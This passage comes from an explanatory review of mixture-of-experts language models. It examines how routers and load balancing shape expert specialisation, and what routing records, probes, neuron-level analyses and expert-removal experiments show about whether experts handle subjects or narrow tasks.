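Here *a* and *b*ₘ are single numbers. Both vectors act on the token only through a dot product with *x*, so both effects point along *x*. The simplest form of training step therefore adds a positive or negative multiple of *x* to each vector.

Because these updates come mainly from tokens that the expert processed, its router vector and input vectors become weighted sums of largely the same tokens. A new token similar to those tends to get a high score from the router and a strong response from the expert's neurons. Ahrac and colleagues also found this pattern in three large models. The weights in these sums differ and can have opposite signs, so the match is only approximate.

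If a router's vectors mostly summarise past tokens, a plain average of those tokens should work nearly as well. Ahrac and colleagues tested this in models with about a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. In one model, they replaced each router vector with a running average of the token vectors its expert had processed. They sent new tokens to the experts with the most similar averages, using biases to keep the load even across experts. Perplexity on the training text was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of biases.

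The gap was small, so grouping tokens by similarity accounts for much of what the learned router does. But it was widest for rare words and disappeared for the most common ones. Most specialist vocabulary is rare, so the averages may miss some distinctions that a chemistry expert would need.

Coupled updates explain why an expert keeps receiving the kinds of tokens it has already processed, but they don't determine what those kinds are. They would reinforce an expert in the same way whether its early tokens were commas, came from chemistry papers, or came from a mixture of anatomy and tax law.

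### One subject or an assortment

Lasy and colleagues distinguish two accounts of what experts specialise in. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, each expert handles one coherent field, such as medicine. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated kinds of content, which they call micro-domains.

The accounts differ only because text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts. With 64 experts and 6,400 micro-domains, each expert would have to handle 100 on average, and the accounts disagree about whether those 100 would be related. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires more experts than clusters. The shortage of experts doesn't favour either account, but Lasy and colleagues give two arguments for expecting each expert's micro-domains to be unrelated.

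One argument extends the idea of superposition from neurons to experts. In superposition, features share neurons, which causes little interference if the features seldom occur together. Anatomy and tax law rarely appear in the same passage, so one expert could use the same neurons for both. Anatomy and diseases often appear together, so an expert that handled both would often have to keep them distinct. On this argument, the model would do better if the router gave related micro-domains to different experts.

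This is an argument by analogy, and there are also reasons to put related micro-domains in the same expert. They can share useful computation. If the names of organs and diseases both draw on Greek and Latin roots, one expert could learn the roots once for both. Some facts also depend on combinations, such as a drug that is dangerous only with a certain disease, and a neuron that takes both features as input can represent such a combination directly. The argument doesn't establish how these benefits compare with the harm from interference.

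The other argument is that load balancing over narrow batches scatters each subject across all the experts, as experiments by Qiu and colleagues showed, so an expert may end up with part of medicine and part of law. This argument is much weaker when developers count expert use over many varied texts.

A subject can also be scattered across experts that each have a coherent speciality. One expert might handle the verbs in every medical and legal text and another the numbers, in which case neither would specialise in medicine.

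### What a linear router implies

The router's simplicity puts some limits on how it can divide tokens. If its vectors are the rows of a matrix *P*, the scores for a token are *Px*, and the difference between two tokens' scores is *P*(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Similar vectors must therefore get similar scores. Wang and colleagues give a bound on this difference:

‖*Px*₁ − *Px*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*Π‖ × ‖Π(*x*₁ − *x*₂)‖ + ‖*P*(*I* − Π)(*x*₁ − *x*₂)‖

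The double bars denote the length of a vector or, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Π keeps only the main directions in which the tokens vary, and *I* − Π keeps the rest. If the tokens vary little outside the main directions, the last term is small, and two tokens that are close along the main directions must have close scores.

Tokens that use similar experts don't necessarily have similar hidden vectors. In the billion-parameter models of Ahrac and colleagues, the router turns a vector of 1,024 numbers into 64 scores, so the vector can change in at least 960 independent directions without changing any score. Wang and colleagues describe similar hidden vectors as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but their bound proves only sufficiency, and they note that very different vectors can get similar scores. Even similar vectors sometimes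 use different experts. If a layer runs eight experts and the eighth and ninth scores are almost tied, a tiny change in the vector can replace one expert with another.

A linear router can also send unrelated subjects to the same expert. Suppose anatomy and tax law correspond to perpendicular directions *a* and *t*. A router vector equal to *a* + *t* gives a high score to tokens with either feature. It can't favour tokens with exactly one feature over tokens with both, but this hardly matters if the two seldom occur together.

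Tokens from the same subject do not necessarily have similar vectors. A comma in a chemistry paper may be closer to a comma in a novel than to the word "catalyst". Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden vectors, not from the routing design. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete and that what the experts can learn also matters. They tested linear and nonlinear experts with the same data and the same kind of linear router, and the clusters separated only when the experts were nonlinear.

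Wang and colleagues' second proposition concerns load balancing. They write each token as *x*ᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token *i*. The scores are then *P*μ + *P*ξᵢ. If *P*μ is higher for expert 1 than for the others, expert 1 has an advantage on every token and tends to be overloaded. A router that comes close to minimising the penalty must therefore satisfy

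*P*μ ≈ *c* × (1, 1, …, 1)

for some number *c*. Adding *c* to every score changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so the common part no longer affects which experts run. The proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes small scores. It also leaves out the language loss, so Wang and colleagues expect only part of this effect in real training.

The features that tokens share depend on the batch. In a varied batch, the tokens may share little beyond being text. In a batch of chemistry papers, μ includes whatever marks them as chemistry, so the penalty trains the router to ignore the signal that a chemistry expert would need. This is a mathematical form of Lasy and colleagues' balancing argument.

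The proposition also bears on another result from Ahrac and colleagues, who trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular, the average similarity between router vectors was about 0.6 with the auxiliary loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 with biases. They explain that the auxiliary loss adds a multiple of every token to every router vector, and conclude that this erodes specialisation.

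But adding the same component to all the vectors would raise every expert's score equally and leave the choice of experts unchanged. The similarity figure alone doesn't show whether this harmless change or a real loss of distinctions occurred. Perplexity was almost the same in the two models (15.09 and 15.01), which is consistent with a harmless change but doesn't prove it, since a model can predict well without specialised experts.

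### Small networks with known parts

Nobody knows the right division of labour for real text, so several groups have built tasks with known parts and checked whether networks divide the work to match those parts.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, used tasks made of explicit rules. In the simplest kind, a network receives two numbers and a label that specifies which rule to combine them with. Rule 1 might be "twice the first minus the second", and rule 2 "the sum of both". The modular networks had one module for each rule. In one version, the researchers assigned each rule to its own module. In the ordinary version, the network had to learn the assignment during training.

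The assigned version did best, and the ordinary one only slightly beat a single large network. Specialisation helped a great deal when there were many rules but little when there were few. Training often failed to find the ideal division, even though the input contained a label for it. In one example, one module never ran and another covered two rules. However, these networks blended the outputs of all their modules, which Jacobs and colleagues had already found discourages specialisation, so a router that selects only a few experts might do better.

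Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, asked how separate two parts of a network must be before they take on separate functions. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd, both were even, or one was odd and one even. Each half could therefore recognise its own digit and needed to send the other half only whether that digit was odd or even.

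The researchers varied the number of connections between the halves from 1 to 10,000 in each direction. They measured specialisation in three ways: how well a half could report each digit after they retrained its output, which half contained the connections most useful for each digit, and how closely each half's activity followed each digit. By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between the halves were present. By the second, it rose gradually from the start as the number of connections fell, but stayed modest until fewer than about 11 per cent were present. A network with clearly modular wiring could therefore have almost no division of function.

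Experts in the same layer seem to be at the separated end of this range because they have no direct connections, but they all read from and write to the residual stream, a very wide channel to later layers. Béna and Goodman's network also had no router to restrict which inputs each half received. Their result is a good reason not to infer separate functions from a modular design, but it doesn't predict how far experts will specialise.

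Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted the toy models of superposition to mixtures of experts. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. With 100 features and 20 internal numbers in total, an undivided network stored the most features per number, and dividing the numbers among more experts reduced this superposition. When only one expert runs, the features in different experts can't interfere with each other. The undivided network recovered the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

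Less superposition didn't give every expert a clear speciality. The researchers trained 100 networks of ten experts each from ordinary random starting parameters, and 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature free of interference. When the researchers started each router with certain features assigned to each expert, the number fell to 335. In smaller networks, experts kept only the most important of their assigned features free of interference. As in Chen and colleagues' proof, the starting parameters strongly affected what each expert learned.

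Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that experts organise around coherent combinations of features. But the features in their data occur independently, so no two are more closely related than any other two. An expert that cleanly stores three of them could correspond to one that handles three branches of medicine or one that handles anatomy, tax law and rhyme. The result is therefore compatible with both of Lasy and colleagues' hypotheses.

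The language experiments of Falke and colleagues are closer to real training because they use natural text. Models that better balanced specialisation with even use of experts also predicted text better. But when the researchers trained the same 98 small configurations on an ordinary mix of text, prediction quality no longer followed the specialisation results. Small models may therefore gain little from specialising on ordinary text, even if larger ones benefit.

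### Which assumptions hold in large models

The experiments differ from large language models most clearly in the number of things to be divided.

| Experiment | Kinds of input | Experts or modules | Running at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4 clusters | 8 | 1 | Nearly perfect division with nonlinear experts |
| Mittal and colleagues | One rule per module | Varied | All | Division often imperfect |
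| Béna and Goodman | 2 digits | 2 | 2 | Strong division only with very few connections |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 100 features | 10 | 1 | 46% of experts stored no feature cleanly |
| Falke and colleagues | 8 languages | 32 | 4 | Good division when balancing covered many texts |

Only Chaudhari and colleagues had more kinds of input than experts, as is normal in a language model. A token of ordinary text also belongs to many kinds at once. The word "acide" in a French chemistry exam is French, a noun, a chemical term and part of a question. Chen and colleagues' proof covers inputs that each belong to one cluster and go to one expert, so it doesn't imply that a large model will have one expert per subject. It also uses fixed inputs, whereas in a transformer the earlier layers are still being trained and can rearrange the vectors that the router receives.

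The results about routers depend on fewer special conditions. Nearly all large models have linear routers, although the hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception. Coupled updates require only that the router and the expert read the same vector through dot products, as they do in the standard design. Both results support the expectation that an expert will receive tokens the model represents similarly.

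It is less certain that those tokens share a subject. The balancing argument should apply more strongly to models trained to balance expert use over a few texts at a time than to Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was trained to balance it over the whole batch. The interference argument is largely untested at small scale, because none of these experiments varied how often related features occurred together.

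## What routing records and probes show about each expert's work

Researchers can check whether an expert's tokens share a subject by recording which experts a trained model's router picks for different texts. In 2024, the developers of three open models did this and reached different conclusions. Mistral found little pattern by subject in its Mixtral model. OpenMoE's developers found that the router chose experts based on the token itself, regardless of the surrounding text. OLMoE's developers found that texts from different domains used markedly different experts.

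Wang and colleagues suspect that training explains the first two results. Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one trained network, and OpenMoE may not have trained for long enough. They also found that in gpt-oss-20b, the influence of the token and its context on routing varies with depth. The first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence and in computer code. The overlap shrank in later layers, as attention added context to the token's vector.

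Differences in expert use are easy to find between very different kinds of text. Wang and colleagues compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones in the middle layer of five models. Texts with similar average vectors used similar experts, and two texts from different collections tended to have less similar vectors than two from the same collection. The models therefore use somewhat different experts for mathematics and general text, but this doesn't show whether any single expert is used mainly for mathematics, as the selective-use test requires.

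### Experts that run on every subject

The experts that a model uses most for mathematics may also be the ones it uses most for everything else. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls such a group a "standing committee". Wang and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that a compact core of experts takes most of the routing weight in every domain, and that only some peripheral experts respond to the subject. They suggest that the core responds to features the texts share, such as syntax. They also point out that these studies used exam questions of under 200 tokens.

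A committee of experts can still form under load balancing, which evens out how often experts run across the training text. A few experts can receive larger weights when they run, or run more often on exam questions, which are only a small part of that text.

Counting how often each expert runs is misleading when a committee of experts runs often on every subject. Suppose expert A runs on 60 per cent of mathematical tokens and 58 per cent of legal ones, while expert B runs on 9 per cent and 1 per cent. A researcher who lists the busiest experts for each subject will find A both times. To find B, the researcher has to compare the two subjects, which shows that B runs nine times as often on mathematical tokens as on legal ones.

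Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer their own question with a yes for all ten models they tested, which range from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They give each expert this score:

score = (share of the domain's tokens that the expert processes) × (share of the expert's tokens that are important − share that are not)

A token counts as important if the model's loss is especially sensitive to its embedding. The cutoff is adjustable, and Do and colleagues got good results when between 15 and 50 per cent of tokens counted as important.

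The formula uses text from only one domain, so a committee member can get the highest score. An expert that runs on 60 per cent of tokens in every subject, with 65 per cent of those tokens important, scores 0.6 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.18. An expert that runs on 15 per cent of mathematical tokens, all of them important, and on nothing else scores 0.15. The procedure also always picks the highest-scoring expert, so it will identify one in every model.

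The evidence that the chosen expert is special comes from a separate test, in which Do and colleagues tripled its routing weight while each model answered a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. All ten models did better than their unaltered versions, with gains of 3 to 45 per cent. Amplifying the expert therefore helps with mathematics, which a routing record could not show. But amplifying a general reasoning expert might help too. Showing that the expert is specific to mathematics would require finding that the same boost helps less with law or history.

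### Two solutions to the same problem

If experts divided the work by content, a model should use much the same experts on two solutions to the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested this by recording which experts three mixture-of-experts models used on 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition and on the solutions that 60 reasoning models had written.

For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together accounted for 80 per cent of the token assignments. To measure the overlap between two lists, they divided the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. If each list has 20 experts and 15 are on both, the overlap is 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent.

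Routing overlapped by about 60 per cent between solutions to the same question by different authors, and also between solutions to different questions by the same author. It overlapped considerably more between two attempts by the same author at the same question. The author therefore affected the routing about as much as the question did.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the patterns resist human interpretation. That conclusion is fair for individual problems, but all the solutions were competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether mathematics and law use different experts. They also varied only one factor at a time, so there is no figure for different authors answering different questions. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the 60 per cent any two mathematical texts would share.

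Routing records from a prompt may also be a poor guide to expert use in the answer that follows. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests, such as to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. While the model read the requests, expert use was almost identical within each pair. Once it began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

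In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, two unrelated prompts, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, used nearly the same experts. Their routes separated as the model wrote its answers. Wang and colleagues think the late layers were preparing the opening words of the reply, which are much the same for every prompt in this model. They found no comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. A researcher who recorded routing only during the prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the choice of late experts in gpt-oss-20b doesn't depend on the subject.

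### Looking inside experts with probes

Herbst and colleagues looked for specialisation inside the experts using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's internal values. They limited each probe to between 1 and 64 neurons. The fewer neurons a probe needs to recognise a concept such as LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, the less the network spreads that concept across neurons.

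One study probed 12 models for 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, computer code and kinds of ordinary text. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe using one neuron often did nearly as well as a probe using 64. Single-neuron probes did much worse in ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters. They did better in OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, than in a 7-billion-parameter ordinary model from the same family. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, than in models that run about 6 per cent.

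Part of this advantage may come from the method. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best probe from anywhere in the model. In OLMoE they could choose among 1,024 experts, while an ordinary model has only one feed-forward network per layer. Comparing more probes makes it more likely that one does well by luck.

The probes for an expert also saw only the tokens that the router had sent to it. If 95% of those tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron's activation. (F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.) Unless the researcher rebalances the examples after this filtering, the score partly reflects the router's sorting. Even without these problems, the result would show only that some expert has a neuron that cleanly detects LaTeX, and that expert could still do much besides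 LaTeX.

### Labels from an expert's strongest examples

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts automatically. They measured an expert's contribution to a token as *g*‖*E*(*x*)‖, its routing weight times the length of its output vector. For each expert, they took the 20 text sequences where this contribution peaked highest and listed the words that the expert's output promoted at those peaks. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, used these to write a one-sentence label. A second copy received the label with ten examples where the expert was active and ten where other experts were, and had to pick out the examples that matched the label. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

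Few of the experts' labels were school subjects. Expert 57 in layer 1 of OLMoE handled chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine" and "-ase", and expert 17 in layer 15 closed LaTeX brackets. In ERNIE-4.5, one expert responded to conjunctions and promoted likely continuations, such as "like" after "boots and the". An expert in Qwen3 responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The closest to a subject expert was one in layer 4 of OLMoE that handled mostly patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, and that a task may occur mainly in one domain but make up only part of it.

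They checked the labels with new sentences. To test a label about idioms, for instance, Gemini might write "We need to address the elephant in the room". If the label is right, the expert should run on "the" and promote "room" as the next word. For 30 experts in OLMoE, with 20 sentences each, the labelled expert was usually the largest contributor to the target word in its layer, or at least among the eight largest.

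OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so ranking among the largest eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Comparing different experts' sentences is more useful. The router consistently selected the labelled expert on sentences written for it, but did so only about 20 per cent of the time on sentences written for other experts, not far above the 12.5 per cent expected if all experts were used equally. The labels therefore predict which text will reach an expert.

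A label may still describe only a small part of what the expert receives. A test that starts from the label can show that idioms go to expert 30, but not that expert 30 processes mostly idioms. In the same way, the invented chemistry expert's share of all chemistry tokens is different from the share of its own tokens that are about chemistry.

Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of related words without using predefined labels, varying the number from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones. They measured how far the words an expert received, or promoted, differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the words that experts promoted were far more distinctive with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence that experts do narrow tasks.

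Some of that difference would appear whatever the experts did. Merging narrow clusters into broad ones can only hide differences, so a finer division almost always gives a higher score. The relatively low score with 10 clusters is more informative, because an expert in biology or code should have stood out there. But this result applies only to vocabulary. A comma in a medical paper falls in the same cluster as a comma in a novel, so the measure would miss an expert that handled punctuation only in medicine.

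### Eleven clusters where one subject predicts one

Lasy and colleagues asked what distinguishes the tokens that the router sends to an expert. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. A feature might correspond to "names of organs" or "dates in legal citations". For each expert, they chose the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

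Lasy and colleagues argue that if an expert handled a single subject, all 20 features should fall in one cluster. If the features had nothing in common, they should fall in about 16.6 clusters, since a few would share a cluster by chance. The averages were 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. An expert's features were therefore more closely related than a random selection, but they covered much more than a single subject.

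The prediction of one cluster is too strict. The 50 clusters cover everything in the text, so medicine might easily span several, such as organs, drugs and hospital procedures, and a genuine medical expert could occupy four or five. The figure for chance is also too high if the clusters differ in size. If ten of the 50 held half of all the features, random selection would give about 15.3 clusters instead of 16.6.

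The way Lasy and colleagues selected features may have added to the variety. They assigned each feature to at most one expert, to isolate what distinguishes the experts from each other. If a broad medical feature predicted the selection of three experts, it could appear on only one expert's list, and the other two lists had to be filled with other features. The averages also come from only one deep layer in each model. The experts may therefore be more coherent than the gap between 11 and 1 suggests, though the true figure is still unlikely to be close to one.

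### Whether the choice of examples explains the disagreement

Both groups studied OLMoE, but Herbst and colleagues found that a single sentence could describe most experts, while Lasy and colleagues found a mixture. They probably disagree partly because they chose examples differently. If load is even, each OLMoE expert processes 125,000 of every million tokens. A label based on the peaks of 20 sequences reflects less than 0.02 per cent of those tokens. An expert that handled anatomy, tax law and rhyme, but produced its largest outputs on anatomy, would get a label that mentioned only anatomy.

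Scoring the label on new examples corrects for this only if they include cases where the expert contributes less. Herbst and colleagues define an active expert by the size of its contribution, so their positive examples may have come from the same upper range of contributions. Lasy and colleagues scored their own descriptions, which combine several features, by how well a language model could use them to predict whether the router would select the expert. These descriptions scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. The two scoring methods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the lower scores are consistent with a harder and more varied set of examples.

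The groups also measured different things. Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router select an expert, and Herbst and colleagues studied when the expert's output is large. An expert could receive eleven kinds of tokens and substantially change only one of them, in which case both descriptions of it would be correct.

A third possibility is that clustering by meaning splits a single task into several clusters. Suppose an expert handles the word "and" in lists of all kinds. Its features might be described as "items in a recipe", "parties to a contract" and "symptoms of a disease". An algorithm that groups descriptions by topic would count three clusters, although the expert does the same job in each. Such an expert would be neither a subject specialist nor a random assortment of features.

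A better test would draw examples from the whole range of an expert's contributions, from strongest to weakest, and find where the label stops fitting. If the label fitted only the top 1 per cent, the choice of examples would explain most of the disagreement. The other 99 per cent would still matter to anyone who wants to delete the expert, because those tokens would also lose its contribution.

### Paths through several layers

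In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) propose that individual experts handle mixtures of meanings, and that a meaning corresponds to the sequence of experts a token visits across layers. They followed 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording only the top-scoring expert in each layer. Some colons marked a type in Python code, some introduced a list or statement, and some separated hours from minutes. Each use followed a visibly different bundle of paths.

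They then traced about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that took identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

To explain this, Ye and colleagues split the router's input vector into two parts, one containing everything that can affect the scores in that layer and the other containing the rest. In six models, a probe using only the first part identified the current layer's top expert about 99 per cent of the time, but the next layer's only about 35 per cent of the time. Each layer therefore sorts tokens by largely different properties. Each choice is coarse, but several in a row can narrow down a meaning, as a few questions about size,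 colour and habitat can narrow down a bird's species.

The language, identity and position of a token were mostly in the part that the router can't read, especially in the middle layers. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that context matters more after the first layer. In the same experiment, a probe could use the unreadable part to predict the current choice of expert about 67 per cent of the time, even though that part has no influence on the choice. The two parts contain related information, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe has found.

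It is less clear that paths are more coherent than other groupings. Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens by clusters of the visible part, the invisible part and the whole vector across the same nine layers. An automatic rater judged at least 95 per cent of the groups interpretable in each case, but the groups differed in how varied their words were. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 different words when grouped by the visible part, 1.4 by the whole vector and 1.1 by the invisible part. Grouping by what the router sees therefore brings together different words with similar functions, while the other groupings mostly collect repetitions of one word.

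Exact paths would also be fairly coherent even if the work were divided arbitrarily among the experts. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so two tokens that follow the same one must have had similar vectors at many layers. Gu and colleagues found that even random, untrained routers send similar tokens to similar experts. Comparing exact paths with those through untrained routers would show how much of the coherence comes from training.

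If Ye and colleagues are right, removal becomes harder. A path is a combination of experts, each of which also belongs to many other paths. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert in gpt-oss-20b would be the top choice for about 3 per cent of the tokens in its layer. Deleting an expert to interrupt the path for nutrients would also interrupt every other path that includes it.

### Sets of neurons that follow the domain

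Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for a smaller unit. They scored every neuron in every routed expert of six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

importance = √[Σ (*p* × *a*)²] × ‖*w*‖

For each token, *p* is the routing weight of the neuron's expert (zero if the expert didn't run) and *a* is the neuron's activity. The sum runs over all tokens in a sample of text, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output. A neuron scores highly if the router often selects its expert and gives it a large weight, if the neuron is very active when the expert runs, or if its output vector is long.

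The text covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All but code came as both multiple-choice questions and free text, making nine groups of 128 documents. Zhou and colleagues divided each group in half and selected the top-scoring 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for each half. The two halves of a group shared 58 to 74 per cent of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random selection would have given an overlap of about 6 per cent.

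The two halves agreed on particular neurons inside the experts as well as on the experts. Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap they would expect if the same number of neurons were drawn at random from each expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so routing mathematics to certain experts can't explain all of it. Most of the gap between domains also remained when they considered only tokens that occur in all of them, so vocabulary doesn't explain the result either.

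The format of the text mattered almost as much as its content. Averaged over several selection sizes, the neuron sets for two halves of the same group overlapped by 67 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 61 per cent for free text. When the content was the same but the format differed, the overlap was 35 per cent. A researcher who used multiple-choice questions to find mathematics neurons would therefore miss most of those that matter for written solutions.

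To find out where these neurons are, Zhou and colleagues then took the neurons selected for only one group, which made up 28 to 40 per cent of each set, and looked for experts that held more of a group's neurons than expected. Suppose mathematics accounts for 20 per cent of all such neurons in a layer but 50 per cent of those in expert 12. That expert has 2.5 times the expected share of mathematics neurons, and it counts as enriched for mathematics if chance is unlikely to explain the excess.

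| Model | Experts enriched for a given group | Share of the group's exclusive neurons in those experts | Correlation between enrichment and routing preference | Extra share of routing on own group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 0.67 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 0.57 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 0.57 | 21 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 0.65 | 20 |
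| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 0.37 | 4 |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 0.64 | 14 |

The paper's introduction gives correlations of 0.42 to 0.71 for what seems to be the same comparison. The last column shows how much larger a share of the routing these experts receive on text from their own group than on other text. The importance score includes routing, which contributes to the correlation. When Zhou and colleagues divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert processed, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

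### How far this reconciles the two sides

The neuron results explain how one model can support both accounts. An expert can contain unusually many mathematics neurons and receive more mathematical tokens, but also contain neurons for medicine and code. Comparing routing between broad domains then shows a preference, as OLMoE's developers found, while listing everything an expert handles shows a mixture, as Lasy and colleagues found in the same model.

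The preference may still be too weak to define a mathematics expert. Most of the neurons that the model uses heavily for a domain are also among the top neurons for another group, and some of the exclusive ones are outside the enriched experts. The ranges that Zhou and colleagues report imply that only about a fifth to a third of a domain's heavily used neurons are both exclusive to it and in an expert enriched for that domain.

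The study doesn't settle whether experts specialise in subjects or in tasks. Its groups are few and broad, and a set of mathematics neurons might be many small mechanisms for closing brackets, copying digits and formatting fractions. These would all be more active in mathematical text, and Herbst and colleagues would count each as a task. The two halves of each group also came from the same collection of documents, so some of the overlap may reflect the style of particular datasets. The low overlap between formats suggests style has a considerable effect.

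The arrangement also changes during training. Zhou and colleagues compared successive saved versions of three families of open models. During pre-training, the main phase of learning from text, the correlation between successive rankings of the neurons was between 0.84 and 0.94, while the ranking of whole experts changed less. During later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, the correlation for neurons was above 0.99. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2026), which uses an index based on sparse-autoencoder features, also reports that specialisation doesn't rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models improve. A map of the experts made halfway through pre-training could therefore be out of date by the end of that phase.

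### Selection, contribution and necessity

A routing record shows which experts ran, but not how much each one contributed. Suppose two experts run on a token with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and their output vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 9. Their weighted contributions have lengths of 0.3 and 0.9, so the expert with the smaller weight changes the stream three times as much. Herbst et al. and Zhou et al. account for this by including the size of each expert's output.

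A large contribution may still have little effect on the answer. Two experts can push the stream in opposite directions and cancel out, or one can change a part of the vector that no later layer uses. Herbst and colleagues' test with new sentences is more specific because it measures how far an expert's output favours a particular word. But it measures only the direct effect on the model's final scores, so it misses cases where an expert in layer 4, for example, matters mainly because an expert in layer 10 uses its output.

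An expert may clearly add to the right word's lead without being necessary. Suppose the right word leads its nearest rival by 5 points and the expert supplies 2 of them. Without the expert, the word still leads by 3, or by 4.5 if the router picks a substitute that supplies 1.5. Measuring an expert's contribution in the intact model therefore doesn't show how well the remaining parts would do without it. Yoon and colleagues ran other sets of experts in place of the ones the router had chosen and found that they could often do well.

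## What happens when experts are removed from ordinary models

Researchers have also switched experts off or deleted them to see how well a model works without them. The results seem to conflict. OLMoE predicts most tokens almost as well when seven of the eight experts active in a layer stop contributing, yet Qwen3-30B-A3B produces repetitive nonsense after losing three of its 6,144 experts. None of the models in these experiments was trained to make its experts separable.

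### One expert at a time

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether statistics about a model's experts predict which will matter when removed. They used three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and four statistics: how often the router picks an expert, how large its output is, how much its activity varies, and how much routing weight it gets when it runs. They tested each statistic in five layers of each model, for 60 combinations, at 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they zeroed the output of the active expert with the highest value of the statistic, then did the same with the lowest, and compared how much each change worsened the model's next-token prediction.

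If a statistic is a good guide, removing the expert it ranks highest should reliably do more harm, but the difference did not pass the statistical tests in any of the 60 combinations. The largest Cohen's *d* (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) was 0.22, which is small.

The effect of output size had the expected sign in 14 of 15 layers, which would rarely happen by chance, but it averaged only about 0.06. Output size may therefore be weakly related to which expert matters for a token, but too weakly to be useful for picking one.

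As a check on their method, Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by the router's weight for the token being tested. This worked only in the last layer of OLMoE, with a *d* of 0.23. They take this as evidence that the experiment could detect a real effect. But they dismissed the barely smaller 0.22 as noise because a second statistical test did not support it, and that test gave only modest support to the 0.23. With 200 positions, the experiment can rule out a strong predictor but can't distinguish a weak one from none.

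They then removed more experts at once from OLMoE, starting with those that had the largest routing weights. The table shows the average rise in loss in nats, the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a rise of 0.083 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.09.

| Layer of OLMoE | Rise in loss, 1 expert removed | Rise in loss, 7 of 8 removed | Perplexity multiplied by (7 removed) |
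|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 | 1.09 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.431 | 1.54 |

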